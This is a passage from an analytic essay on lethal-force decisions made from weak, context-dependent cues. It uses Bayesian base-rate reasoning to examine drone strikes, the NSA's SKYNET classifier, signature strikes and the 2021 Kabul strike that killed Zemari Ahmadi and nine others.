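# The "white van" dilemma: using lethal force on weak and context-dependent evidence

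## What the decision is and who makes it

Soldiers and drone crews often have to decide whether to attack a vehicle or a person on slight evidence, such as the route taken, the time of day, or a failure to slow down. Each fact usually has an innocent explanation, and its meaning depends on the circumstances. The "white van" dilemma is a convenient label for such decisions. The following case is invented, but real ones share its main features.

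Friendly troops are raiding a house after dark. A white panel van with three people inside drives towards them with its headlights off. A soldier fires a warning shot, but the van does not stop. The crew of an armed drone has the van on camera. The van will reach the house in two minutes, and the commander must decide before then whether to use lethal force.

The three people may be fighters coming to help the men in the house, or they may have packed the van with explosives. They may also be a family who live a few doors further on, driving without headlights because they fear drawing fire, who mistook the warning shot for part of the fighting they could already hear. Three civilians will die if the commander strikes and they are a family, but if the commander waits and they are attackers, soldiers who were relying on someone else to watch the road may die. The available cues (observable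 facts that might mark the van as hostile) don't settle which they are, because either group might drive without headlights and fail to stop. The probability that they are hostile depends on more than these cues. A longer look would help, but it would use up the two minutes. A second warning shot or a burst of fire into the road ahead would also take time, and neither is sure to work.

### Who does what

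Several people share the work of seeing the van, interpreting it and ordering the attack. The fullest public record of how this work is divided comes from a strike on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010. The strike killed 23 civilians according to village elders, and 15 or 16 according to US investigators. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reconstructs the events from the investigators' transcripts and interviews.

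The ground force commander in Afghanistan authorised the strike, and the crews of two helicopters carried it out. A joint terminal attack controller, who directs aircraft on behalf of a ground unit, worked alongside the commander and took radio reports from the crew of the Predator drone that followed the vehicles. The drone crew sat at an air base in Nevada. The pilot flew the aircraft, the sensor operator worked its cameras, and a mission intelligence coordinator handled intelligence. Image analysts in Florida, whom the crews call screeners, watched the same video and gave their own opinion of it.

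A commander in such a chain decides largely on other people's descriptions. In Uruzgan, the screeners reported children near the vehicles more than once. The drone crew disputed the reports, and after some negotiation with the controller the description changed from "children" to "adolescents". According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the military's own investigation found that inaccurate reporting by the crew had led the ground commander to believe that insurgents were rushing to reinforce others in the village. The crew seem to have been surprised when the helicopters attacked.

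In the later campaign against the Islamic State, US forces ran many strikes from strike cells. These are teams of analysts, sensor operators, lawyers and a commander who direct air and drone attacks. In the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022), Wes Bryant, a retired attack controller, describes them as operations centres that support ground troops from the air. He says their staff manage sensors, communications, intelligence and weapons at the same time.

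When such a cell is watching the van, the sensor operator keeps the camera on it and can report whether it is slowing down. The analyst tries to work out what that means by checking whether the van has been near the house before and whether anyone on an intercepted radio is talking about it. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center*, the lawyer in a fast strike considers whether the data behind the identification are sufficient and accurate, whether the attack would comply with the law and with orders, whether there are safeguards against hitting friendly troops, and whether the right officer has approved it.

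The exchange between commander and lawyer can be very short. Military Times' *Inside the anti-Islamic State air campaign command center* (2016) describes a general who turned to a military lawyer, heard no concerns and approved an attack on an oil well. AFCENT, the US air command for the Middle East, keeps at least one lawyer on its operations floor at all times. Its lawyers also prepare training material for controllers and aircrews, which probably matters more than live advice in a case like the van, where there is time for about one question.

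Sources disagree about how far down the chain of command the power to approve strikes goes. In the campaign that Military Times described, every strike needed approval from an officer ranked one-star general or higher. The New York Times later reported that in one secret cell in Syria, relatively low-ranking commandos had ordered most of the strikes. Bryant, who is defending his own profession, replies that enlisted personnel have never held final approval. He says a senior officer gives it, or delegates it to a subordinate commander so that help reaches troops in time. In both the Times's account and Bryant's, authority moved down towards the commanders closest to the fighting, and the commander in the van case is one of them.

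### Planned strikes and strikes decided in minutes

US doctrine divides targeting by time into deliberate and dynamic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines deliberate targeting as preparing action against targets that planners know to exist. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current day's operations. Some of these are known targets that nobody had planned to attack that day, while others, like the van, are unexpected.

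Many people are involved in approving a planned strike. CENTCOM's *Fires Team brings coalition together for Operation Inherent Resolve* describes a coalition headquarters where one member of the targeting team reviewed all the intelligence reporting on a proposed target and judged whether to strike it. Another briefed the commanding general, who had to approve the strike, and the team notified a strike cell in Baghdad or Erbil. U.S. Africa Command has military lawyers review each person its staff propose as a target, and says it does not strike without "near certainty" that the person in view is the one it intended. Bryant says deliberate approvals take hours, days or even weeks.

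A strike on the van would be a fast one, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding the van means picking it up on a sensor. Fixing it means pinpointing it and identifying it as something worth attacking. Tracking it means keeping it in view, because a crew that loses it may have to start again. In the "target" step, which can be the longest, staff choose a weapon, check the rules and the list of places they may not strike, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and obtain approval. The attack follows, and then an assessment of its result.

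Doing all this in minutes means doing several steps at once. If the aircraft that found the van is armed, finding and fixing become almost a single step, and the attack may go ahead without a lengthy approval. The doctrine also recommends giving the authority to engage to the command post with the best information, even if it is not the most senior.

A commander deciding whether to strike the van is bound by the same law as a planner with three weeks to prepare, but knows far less about the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general rigour in fast and planned strikes, but accept that staff may know the target in less detail in a fast one. The U.S. Air Force lists risk to non-combatants among the drawbacks of deciding quickly, which commanders are expected to balance against the risk of attacking too late.

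### What makes a target lawful

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, rests on the rule of distinction, which allows armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A person or thing in one of those categories is a lawful target. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. An arms depot is an obvious example, and a van can become a military objective if fighters are using it to reach the fight.

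Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the standard wording that the International Committee of the Red Cross repeats in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. Suppose the commander knows that the van is carrying two fighters and a child. The fighters are lawful targets but the child is not, so proportionality governs whether the attack may go ahead. It does not resolve doubt about whether there are any fighters in the van, which the law covers with separate rules.

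Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and spare civilians. They include using information from all available sources, choosing a different weapon, and waiting for a time or place that puts fewer people at risk. In Uruzgan, the air controller began arranging for a gunship to fire between the vehicles and the troops, to disrupt the vehicles' journey without hitting them. Before that happened, the gunship's crew asked for a drone with a more powerful camera, and the controller agreed. An attacker with only two minutes has fewer such options, because a precaution is not feasible if there is no time to take it.

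Soldiers encounter these principles mainly through rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a country's forces may fight. In the Uruzgan transcript, which covers about five hours, Holder found frequent references to the rules of engagement but none to the law of war. Those rules required positive identification, defined as "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. The near certainty that U.S. Africa Command describes instead concerns whether the person in view is the one its staff have already selected. Nobody has selected the people in the van beforehand, so the commander has to establish what kind of people they are and may never discuss their names.

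### Who they are and what they are doing

A person can be a lawful target because of their status or their conduct. Troops may attack a member of the enemy's armed forces at any time, even one who is asleep or driving to dinner, unless that person has surrendered or is out of action through wounds or sickness. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection from attack, but only while taking part.

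American rules of engagement contain a similar division. Commanders may designate an armed group a "declared hostile force", and US troops may then attack its members without waiting for a threatening move. Troops may use force against anyone else in self-defence, in response to a hostile act or to hostile intent, meaning an apparent threat of imminent attack. Hostile intent is distinct from direct participation, which is a term from the law of war, but many cases meet both descriptions, such as a driver taking a car bomb to the house.

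Status is easy to establish when the enemy wears a uniform. Members of armed groups often don't, so the attacker has to infer membership from other evidence, including behaviour. U.S. Africa Command counts people as possible combatants if they are "formally or functionally" part of a group engaged in hostilities. It also calls people combatants if they take a direct part in the conflict or if their hostile actions purposefully and materially support it. The term therefore covers both people targeted for their membership and people targeted for their acts, although the evidence for each is different.

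If good intelligence places members of a declared hostile group inside the van, the commander does not need the evidence from the headlights or the warning shot, and the main danger is mistaken identity. If nobody knows who the three people are, the commander has only their conduct to go on, and the danger is misreading it.

Critics allege that commanders can also stretch the idea of self-defence. The New York Times reported that the cell in Syria had come to claim self-defence for nearly every strike, even miles from any fighting. Bryant replies that a column of gun trucks closing on friendly troops is a threat even when it is miles away, so distance is not the test. He agrees that striking a vehicle merely driving down a road would not qualify as self-defence without further evidence, such as vetted intelligence on its occupants, intercepted communications or live reconnaissance. Still,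 the rules can be interpreted broadly. US forces justified the Uruzgan strike as a response to hostile intent, although the vehicles were by then 21 kilometres from the village where the American troops had landed.

### Where software enters

A decision support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends targets for a human who decides on the attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, identify uses ranging from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Its computer-vision models put a yellow box around possible targets in live video, and the user can compare the available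 aircraft and order a strike from the same screen. In the van case, such a system might draw a box around the vehicle, bring up earlier sightings and propose a weapon before the commander had spoken to the analyst. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) notes that seamless links between every sensor, decision-maker and weapon are still largely an aspiration.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People decide beforehand, in general terms, what types of target it may attack, in what area and for how long, so nobody would decide whether to attack this particular van. Blanchard and Bruun note that errors also lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision support systems. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian vehicle, an attack follows unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by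 a decision support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. Whether a system operates as one or the other can depend on a setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which a human operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator.

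## How much a weak signal is worth as evidence

The commander watching the van needs to know how likely the people inside are to be hostile, given what the crew have seen. Bayes' rule gives this probability from two kinds of number. The base rate is the share of hostile vehicles among all those the crew could have observed in that place and time. The likelihood ratio of a cue is how many times more often it appears among hostile vehicles than among civilian ones. A cue with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives the example of a soldier who takes someone for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The soldier may be right, but only by luck, because the charity helps combatants too.

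The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 5 is the same as odds of 1 to 4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence are the odds before it multiplied by its likelihood ratio. For three cues that are independent of one another, this becomes:

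odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

### The van in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 vehicles in the area are hostile, so the odds before any cue are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. Driving towards the site after curfew is 12 times as common among hostile vehicles as among civilian ones. Unlit headlights are 5 times as common, and continuing past a warning is twice as common. Multiplying the three ratios gives 120, which makes the odds 120 to 199 and the probability that the van is hostile about 38%.

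Counting vehicles gives the same answer. Of 10,000 vehicles, 50 are hostile and 9,950 are civilian. Suppose 60% of the hostile vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones drive towards the site after curfew, which leaves 30 hostile vehicles and about 500 civilian ones. Half of the 30 and a tenth of the 500 have their headlights off, which leaves 15 and 50. Of these, 80% of the hostile drivers and 40% of the civilians continue past a warning. That leaves 12 hostile vehicles and 20 civilian ones, and the van could be any of the 32.

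All three cues point towards an attack, yet the van is still more likely to be civilian because civilian vehicles far outnumbered hostile ones to begin with. Someone who forgot this and read the 120 as the odds of hostility would put the probability above 99%. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

### Cues that overlap

The calculation is valid only if the cues are independent, so that a civilian who is out after curfew is no more likely than any other to drive without lights. That is doubtful, because people breaking a curfew have a reason to avoid being seen. If 40% of civilians out after curfew drive unlit, instead of 10%, and the figure for hostile drivers stays at 50%, the headlight ratio falls from 5 to 1.25. The three ratios then multiply to 30, and the probability that the van is hostile drops to about 13%. Of the 10,000 vehicles, 12 hostile ones and 80 civilian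 ones would show all three cues.

The crew have seen the same things in both calculations. In the second, the van being out after curfew already accounts for most of the evidence the headlights seemed to add. Two cues can also be stronger evidence together than their separate ratios suggest, as they would be if attackers who drive unlit were especially determined to ignore warnings.

### The base rate during a raid

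On an ordinary night, 5 vehicles in 1,000 might be hostile. During a raid, fighters may be coming to help the men in the house while most families stay indoors, so suppose 1 vehicle in 10 is hostile. The odds before any cue are now 1 to 9, and the same cues lead to a very different probability that a vehicle is hostile.

| Base rate | Cues independent | Civilians out after curfew often drive unlit |
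|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 38% | 13% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 77% |

The higher base rate also creates a risk of counting a cue twice. An intelligence officer might arrive at 1 in 10 by thinking about vehicles that drive towards a raid at night. That figure would already reflect the van's direction and the hour, so multiplying by 12 would count them again. Without the 12, the 93% falls to 53% and the 77% to 22%.

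The answer therefore depends on quantities that nobody in the strike cell has measured. To find the headlight ratio, someone would have to count how many civilians in that district drive without headlights after curfew and compare them with a decent sample of attackers. Past strikes are a poor source for that sample, because the force that carried them out may never learn whom it killed. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* mentions records in which US officials classed the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown".

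The rule is still useful without good numbers, because it shows which guesses matter most. In this example, asking a local officer whether families in the area drive without lights would help more than studying the van's headlights more closely. How high the probability must be to permit a strike is a separate, moral question.

### How context changes a cue

A cue's likelihood ratio depends on the setting. Suppose the van sits low on its springs, as 60% of vans carrying explosives do. In winter, when only 3% of civilian vans in the district carry heavy loads, the ratio is 20. At harvest time, when 40% of them are full of produce, it is 1.5. An analyst who learned the cue in winter and applied the same ratio at harvest time would overstate the cue's weight by a factor of more than thirteen.

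Leaving the main road just before a checkpoint looks like an attempt to avoid a search. It may be a strong cue if the checkpoint is quick and most drivers go straight through, but it is weaker if the queue takes an hour or a flood has closed the road, because ordinary drivers will turn off too. Similarly, a two-minute stop beside a culvert where fighters have buried bombs before means more than the same stop outside a bakery. In each case, the difference is mainly in how civilians behave, so judging the cue requires knowing what civilians do there.

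The raid itself can weaken a cue. A warning shot on a quiet road is hard to misunderstand, so a driver who ignores it stands out. When gunfire is already coming from the house, a family may not realise that anyone is warning them, and the likelihood ratio for driving on moves closer to 1. The raid can also raise the base rate, and a commander who allows only for that will overestimate the danger.

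### What one more minute is worth

Suppose the van is about to pass a lane that leads to a group of houses, and that 60% of civilian vans would turn into the lane, compared with 5% of hostile ones. If the commander starts with a 38% probability that the van is hostile and waits a minute, that probability drops to about 5% if the van turns off and rises to about 59% if it drives on.

Of 100 such vans, 38 would be hostile and 62 civilian, and a commander who struck immediately would hit them all. One who waited and struck only those that drove on would hit 36 hostile vans and 25 civilian ones. Waiting would spare 37 civilian vans, but the two hostile vans that turned off might still come back. It would also leave one minute instead of two to stop the other 36, so some of them might reach the soldiers.

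The minute is useful only if the crew might see something that would change the decision. A commander who would hold fire even at a 59% probability that the van is hostile gains nothing from it in this example. Using the minute to confirm that the headlights are still off would also add little, since that mostly repeats what the crew already know. The starting probability matters too. If the commander starts at 93%, a van that turns into the lane still has a slightly better than even chance of being hostile.

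### Searching many people for a few

So far the crew have been watching one van because it drove towards a raid. Surveillance systems often check a whole population instead, looking for anyone who seems suspicious. Such a search is bound to pick out some innocent people, even if it flags only those who match a long list of coincidences.

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks everyone against 1,000 signs and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each sign, so the average innocent person matches five by chance. About 0.02% match 15 or more, which comes to roughly 226 people in a city of one million innocents. The chance of matching 15 particular signs chosen in advance is only about 3 in 10³⁵, but that figure greatly understates the risk of a false alert because the system accepts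 any 15 of the 1,000.

Some people match more signs by chance than others. In the same model, someone who can expect ten chance matches instead of five, perhaps because they live near the fighting, has about an 8% chance of a false alert, which is more than 300 times the risk at five. Pollanen also finds that correlation between signs makes such systems less reliable. For example, a weekly trip to a market town might match a dozen location signs at once, although it is only one fact about the person. The model covers only innocent people, so it does not show how many real targets a system would catch.

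Europe screens air passengers in a comparable way. According to Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, a system with an assumed accuracy of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year in the European Union. Officials must review each match before passing it on, and a wrongly flagged passenger usually faces further scrutiny.

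The relevant base rate therefore depends on how the van came to the crew's attention. If it drove up the road they were guarding, the base rate is for vehicles on that road during a raid. If software picked it out of 10,000 vehicles across the province, the base rate is for all 10,000, and one of them would look the most suspicious even if none were a threat.

### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) searched for suspects in this way among phone users in Pakistan. *SKYNET* (2015), a set of NSA slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden later leaked, describes an attempt to find couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts had seven phone-and-SIM pairs belonging to known couriers and looked for others used in similar ways among about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan.

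They used metadata, which records where phones went and whom they contacted but not what was said. A second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists cues such as overnight trips, repeated visits to places of interest, frequent SIM card changes, often switching the phone off, and receiving calls but not making them. Each of these can be innocent, and the programme looked for people who combined them the way couriers did.

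To test the method, the analysts left out each known courier in turn, trained a classifier on the rest, and checked whether it could find the missing one among 100,000 randomly chosen phones whose users they assumed were innocent. Comparing each phone with an average courier gave false-alarm rates of 20% or more. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones when set to miss half the couriers. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", keeping phones with "interesting" travel patterns, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

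A test that flags 50% of couriers and 0.008% of everyone else has a likelihood ratio of 6,250, which makes it much stronger evidence than the van's three cues, whose combined ratio is 120. But across 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.008% still produces about 4,400 false alarms, and a rate of 0.18% produces 99,000. *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) points out that 0.008% would be an exceptionally good rate for a spam filter, where a mistake does very little harm.

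The chance that a flagged phone belonged to a courier depends on how many couriers there were. If there were 100, a number made up for illustration, the better version of the test would flag 50 of them and 4,400 other people, so the chance would be about 1%. It would reach 50% only if Pakistan had 8,800 couriers. The error rates are also uncertain, since the miss rate came from only seven couriers and a false-alarm rate of 0.008% amounts to eight phones in the test sample of 100,000.

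The analysts could also rank the phones and look only at the highest scores. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500, while a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, though they called the results preliminary. It suggests that the scores picked up something real. But the NSA monitored people for many reasons, and The Intercept (2015) found that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency.

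The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide labelled Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied. The label may not have come from SKYNET, because Zaidan already had a number on a terrorism watch list. Hosni and Vulpiani note that he was certainly "linked" to al-Qaeda, in the sense that reporting on it meant meeting its members. A ratio of 6,250 compares couriers with the general population, most of whom have no such contacts. Among journalists who cover al-Qaeda, the same travel and calls might barely help distinguish a courier from a reporter.

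People disagree about what the NSA did with the scores. The Intercept reported that the United States often identifies drone targets partly from metadata, and quoted Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, as saying "we kill people based on metadata". A 2016 Ars Technica article, in which the data scientist Patrick Ball criticised SKYNET's methods, suggested that many of the dead may have been innocent. In the Guardian, Martin Robbins questioned whether and how anyone had used the programme to choose targets. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about the programme.

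Just Security considers it unlikely that officials chose targets from SKYNET alone, and more likely that they used it as one source among several. The second set of slides fits that view, since it includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and lists the courier models alongside several other kinds of analysis. The test would produce 99,000 false alarms across the population at one setting, but that figure does not show how many people the United States targeted or killed.

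The scores would be more defensible as one source among several, provided that the other sources were independent. Suppose a flagged person has a 1% chance of being a courier, and an informant then names the same person. If the informant's word has a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability rises to about 50%. But the informant may have named that person only because of the person's frequent trips to meet al-Qaeda figures, which also produced the high score. The two pieces of evidence would then overlap, as the curfew and the headlights did, and the true probability would be below 50%.

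## Pattern of life: judging a vehicle by its routine

SKYNET searched phone records for people who travelled and made calls like couriers. A drone crew can build a similar record by following a vehicle with a camera and noting where it goes, when, and whom its occupants meet. Analysts use this record, which the military calls a pattern of life, to infer who someone is or what they are doing.

Analysts first work out what is normal for the neighbourhood and the vehicle, such as when the market opens, which road the lorries use and where the van spends the night. They then look for departures from that routine, such as a midnight trip by a van that usually delivers bread in the morning. Next, they link places and people. If the van stops at a house where a known bomb-maker lives, they take more interest in the driver and the next house the driver visits. Finally, they infer the driver's role,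 such as courier, lookout or baker.

The later steps depend on the first, learning the van's routine. A midnight trip on a Thursday isn't unusual if the van makes one every week, but analysts who started watching that day can't know whether it does. A mistake in linking also spreads, because each place a wrongly suspected driver visits becomes suspect too.

If intelligence officers already have a file on a bomb-maker, the file contains the reason for thinking him a lawful target, and his routine only has to help show that he is the man in the van. When nobody knows who the driver is, the routine also has to provide the reason for thinking him a lawful target.

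### Signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern linked to fighters. In a lecture at UCLA, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller contrasted them with "personality" strikes on known individuals, such as the one that killed the American-born Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. He said signature strikes made up the overwhelming majority of US drone attacks. His abstract in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers.

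In *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, Heller (2013) examined the signatures that the United States had reportedly used and whether each would make someone a lawful target under the law of war. He found some legally adequate, including planning attacks, transporting weapons and handling explosives. He found others inadequate, including being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, and consorting with known militants. He considered a third group doubtful, including armed men travelling towards a conflict, who might be going to join either side or to defend their own village, and "facilitators", a word that could cover a bomb-maker's supplier or his landlord.

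This sorting is based on what a signature would prove if the analysts had read the scene correctly. Handling explosives is an adequate signature, but a camera may show only men lifting containers into a car.

Being a man of military age is very weak evidence that someone is a fighter. Almost all the fighters in a district may be such men, but so are perhaps a quarter of the civilians, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. If 1 person in 200 is a fighter, learning that someone is a man of military age raises the probability from 0.5% to about 2%. That is far too low to identify a fighter, and there is also a moral objection to killing someone based on group statistics.

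The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials called this simple logic, because people in an area of known terrorist activity were probably up to no good. Heller's *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) treats the practice as the administration's definition of a combatant for signature strikes. The Times, however, described how officials counted the dead, which may differ from how they chose whom to attack. Even so, if officials record mistaken strikes as successes, nobody can use the record to find out how often strikes based on a signature hit the wrong people.

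A visit to a suspect building is harder to judge because its value as evidence depends on who else goes there. Suppose fighters meet upstairs in a house where a family runs a shop on the ground floor. If 10 fighters and 190 customers come in a week, a visitor has a 5% chance of being a fighter. Someone who arrives after the shop has shut and stays for three hours is much more likely to be one, but may still be a relative or a doctor. Consorting with militants fails Heller's legal test because knowing a militant is not the same as fighting alongside one. These inferences also assume that the analysts are watching the right house.

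Carrying a rifle can be a much better sign, but how much better depends on how many civilians carry one. In a city where 2% of civilian men carry one openly and 95% of fighters do, the likelihood ratio is nearly 50. In parts of rural Yemen, where many civilian men go armed, the ratio might be below 2. Heller classed armed men travelling in trucks through territory held by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch as an inadequate signature. A mortar in the truck would be stronger evidence, since few people carry one for protection or out of custom.

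### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days later, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla that had just pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International.

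General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, described the day in a press briefing transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders at the airport and the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence, some of them conflicting, about imminent threats. The intelligence repeatedly indicated that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack. Other intelligence pointed to a compound that ISIS-K planners were reportedly using. Up to six Reaper drones began watching the compound on the morning of 29 August, and a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52.

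Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan and often appears in threat reports. Thousands of cars would have matched the tip. This one stood out because it had stopped at the compound, so the case against its driver depended heavily on whether the compound was the right one.

The drones followed the car for eight hours. The times below and most of the strike cell's interpretations come from McKenzie's account, and most of the innocent explanations come from Just Security.

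| Time | What the drones showed | How it looked to the strike cell | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men left the car and took a bag from a man at the compound | A computer bag, like one used in the airport bombing | Ahmadi collecting a laptop bag from his boss |
| 9:35 | The car, now carrying three men, reached a second compound | A stop on a suspect's route | The office of the aid organisation |
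| 11:19 | The men unloaded bags and jugs there | A report had just come in of an ISIS-K cell leader dropping off supplies | Men unloading a car at Ahmadi's workplace |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men at the same office loaded the boot | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home |
| 16:51 | The car backed into a courtyard and a man walked up to it | A bomber close to the airport, with an accomplice | Ahmadi arriving home, and his cousin, a former US military contractor |
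| 16:53 | The missile caused a larger fireball than expected | Proof of explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind the car |

The car had also picked up a passenger on the way to the office, and it dropped people off one at a time in the late afternoon. A man giving colleagues a lift to and from work would do the same. The whole journey looked like a working day, but the strike cell concentrated on the bag, the containers and the distance to the airport.

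McKenzie said the cell had not rushed. It had cross-checked what it saw against all the available intelligence and concluded with "reasonable certainty", the standard its rules required, that the car was an imminent threat. To reduce the risk to civilians, it fired once the car was stationary and set the missile to explode inside. He called the strike a mistake and took responsibility.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, independently reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His full report is classified. According to the public summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), the people involved believed they were attacking an imminent threat, but the car, its contents and its driver posed none. Said found no violation of the law of war. He blamed "execution errors" combined with communication breakdowns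 and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

The error probably began with the compound. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, Said says that the intelligence was probably sound, but that the inference linking it to "that house and that car" was wrong. He also told reporters, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, that US forces had never tracked the Corolla they should have been following. The tip may therefore have been accurate, but about another car. McKenzie had earlier insisted that the compound was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K, and said that militants fired rockets at the airport from there or nearby the next day. Just Security cites later New York Times reporting that the military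 still did not know where the ISIS-K building was.

Nobody in the strike cell realised there were children in the courtyard. Said found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, though he considered the child easy to miss in real time. The support teams operating the drones could pass extra context to the cell only through a secure chat. According to press reports cited by Just Security, CIA analysts elsewhere had seen signs of children, but their warning did not reach the operators in time.

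After the strike, officials interpreted the evidence in much the same way. Central Command said that "significant secondary explosions" showed the car had held a substantial amount of explosive material, and said it had no indications of civilian casualties. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon Reverses Itself* (2021). The military withdrew these claims on 17 September, a week after the New York Times identified Ahmadi.

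In 2023 the Times obtained 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation through a freedom of information lawsuit. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that six of the nine witnesses learned almost immediately that the missile might have killed civilians, one of them about 20 minutes after the strike. McKenzie had said, correctly, in 2021 that his command acknowledged the possibility of civilian deaths within about six hours, but the file shows that its analysts had concluded within three hours that three children were dead.

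### Does watching for longer help?

When fighters wear no uniform, a force has to rely partly on behaviour to identify them. Without pattern-of-life evidence, it would have to rely more on informants, intercepted calls or snap judgements at the roadside, all of which can be wrong. Long observation can also clear people. Two weeks of video might have shown Ahmadi making much the same journey every working day, and a neighbour or colleague could easily have explained it.

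McKenzie made a version of this defence, saying that in an ordinary counter-terrorism strike the military would watch the target from several aircraft and develop an "extended pattern of life", but that the threat to the airport had left no time for this. Said's recommendations likewise covered only urgent, defensive strikes in cities. On this view, the strike doesn't discredit pattern-of-life analysis, because eight hours of video was too little to do it properly.

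More video helps only if the analysts are willing to count some of it in the driver's favour. In Kabul they had already seen several things that pointed towards innocence, such as the hours he spent at an aid organisation's office, but they did not know what the building was. Identifying it would probably have helped more than watching the car for another day, since a second trip to the same unidentified compound could easily have looked like a second meeting with the plotters.

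Watching a vehicle for longer also increases the risk of chance matches, as checking more signs did in Pollanen's model. Suppose each of the 60 intelligence reports had a 5% chance of fitting some part of an innocent driver's day. If the matches were independent, the driver would fit three reports on average and have about a 95% chance of fitting at least one. The report about a cell leader dropping off supplies came in as Ahmadi and his passengers were unloading the car, but many other people in Kabul must have been delivering something that morning.

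The strike cell's interpretations also depended on one another. A laptop bag is suspicious if its owner has just left a terrorist safe house, and so are the containers he later puts in his car. If the house is the wrong one, there is little reason to suspect either. The cell seemed to have half a dozen pieces of evidence, but most of them had little value unless it was right about the house.

Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, told The Intercept that everyone was "primed to look for another car bomb", and that people who are primed and then given little time take mental shortcuts. Extra time would ease the time pressure but not the priming. Said's recommendations included procedures to reduce confirmation bias. According to Just Security, one of these was red-teaming, in which someone is assigned to argue against the team's conclusion. In Kabul that person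 might have asked who owned the second compound, or how many white Corollas had passed the first one that morning. Zenko doubted that the recommendations would change much, because investigators had made similar ones after earlier strikes.

### Strikes on alleged drug boats

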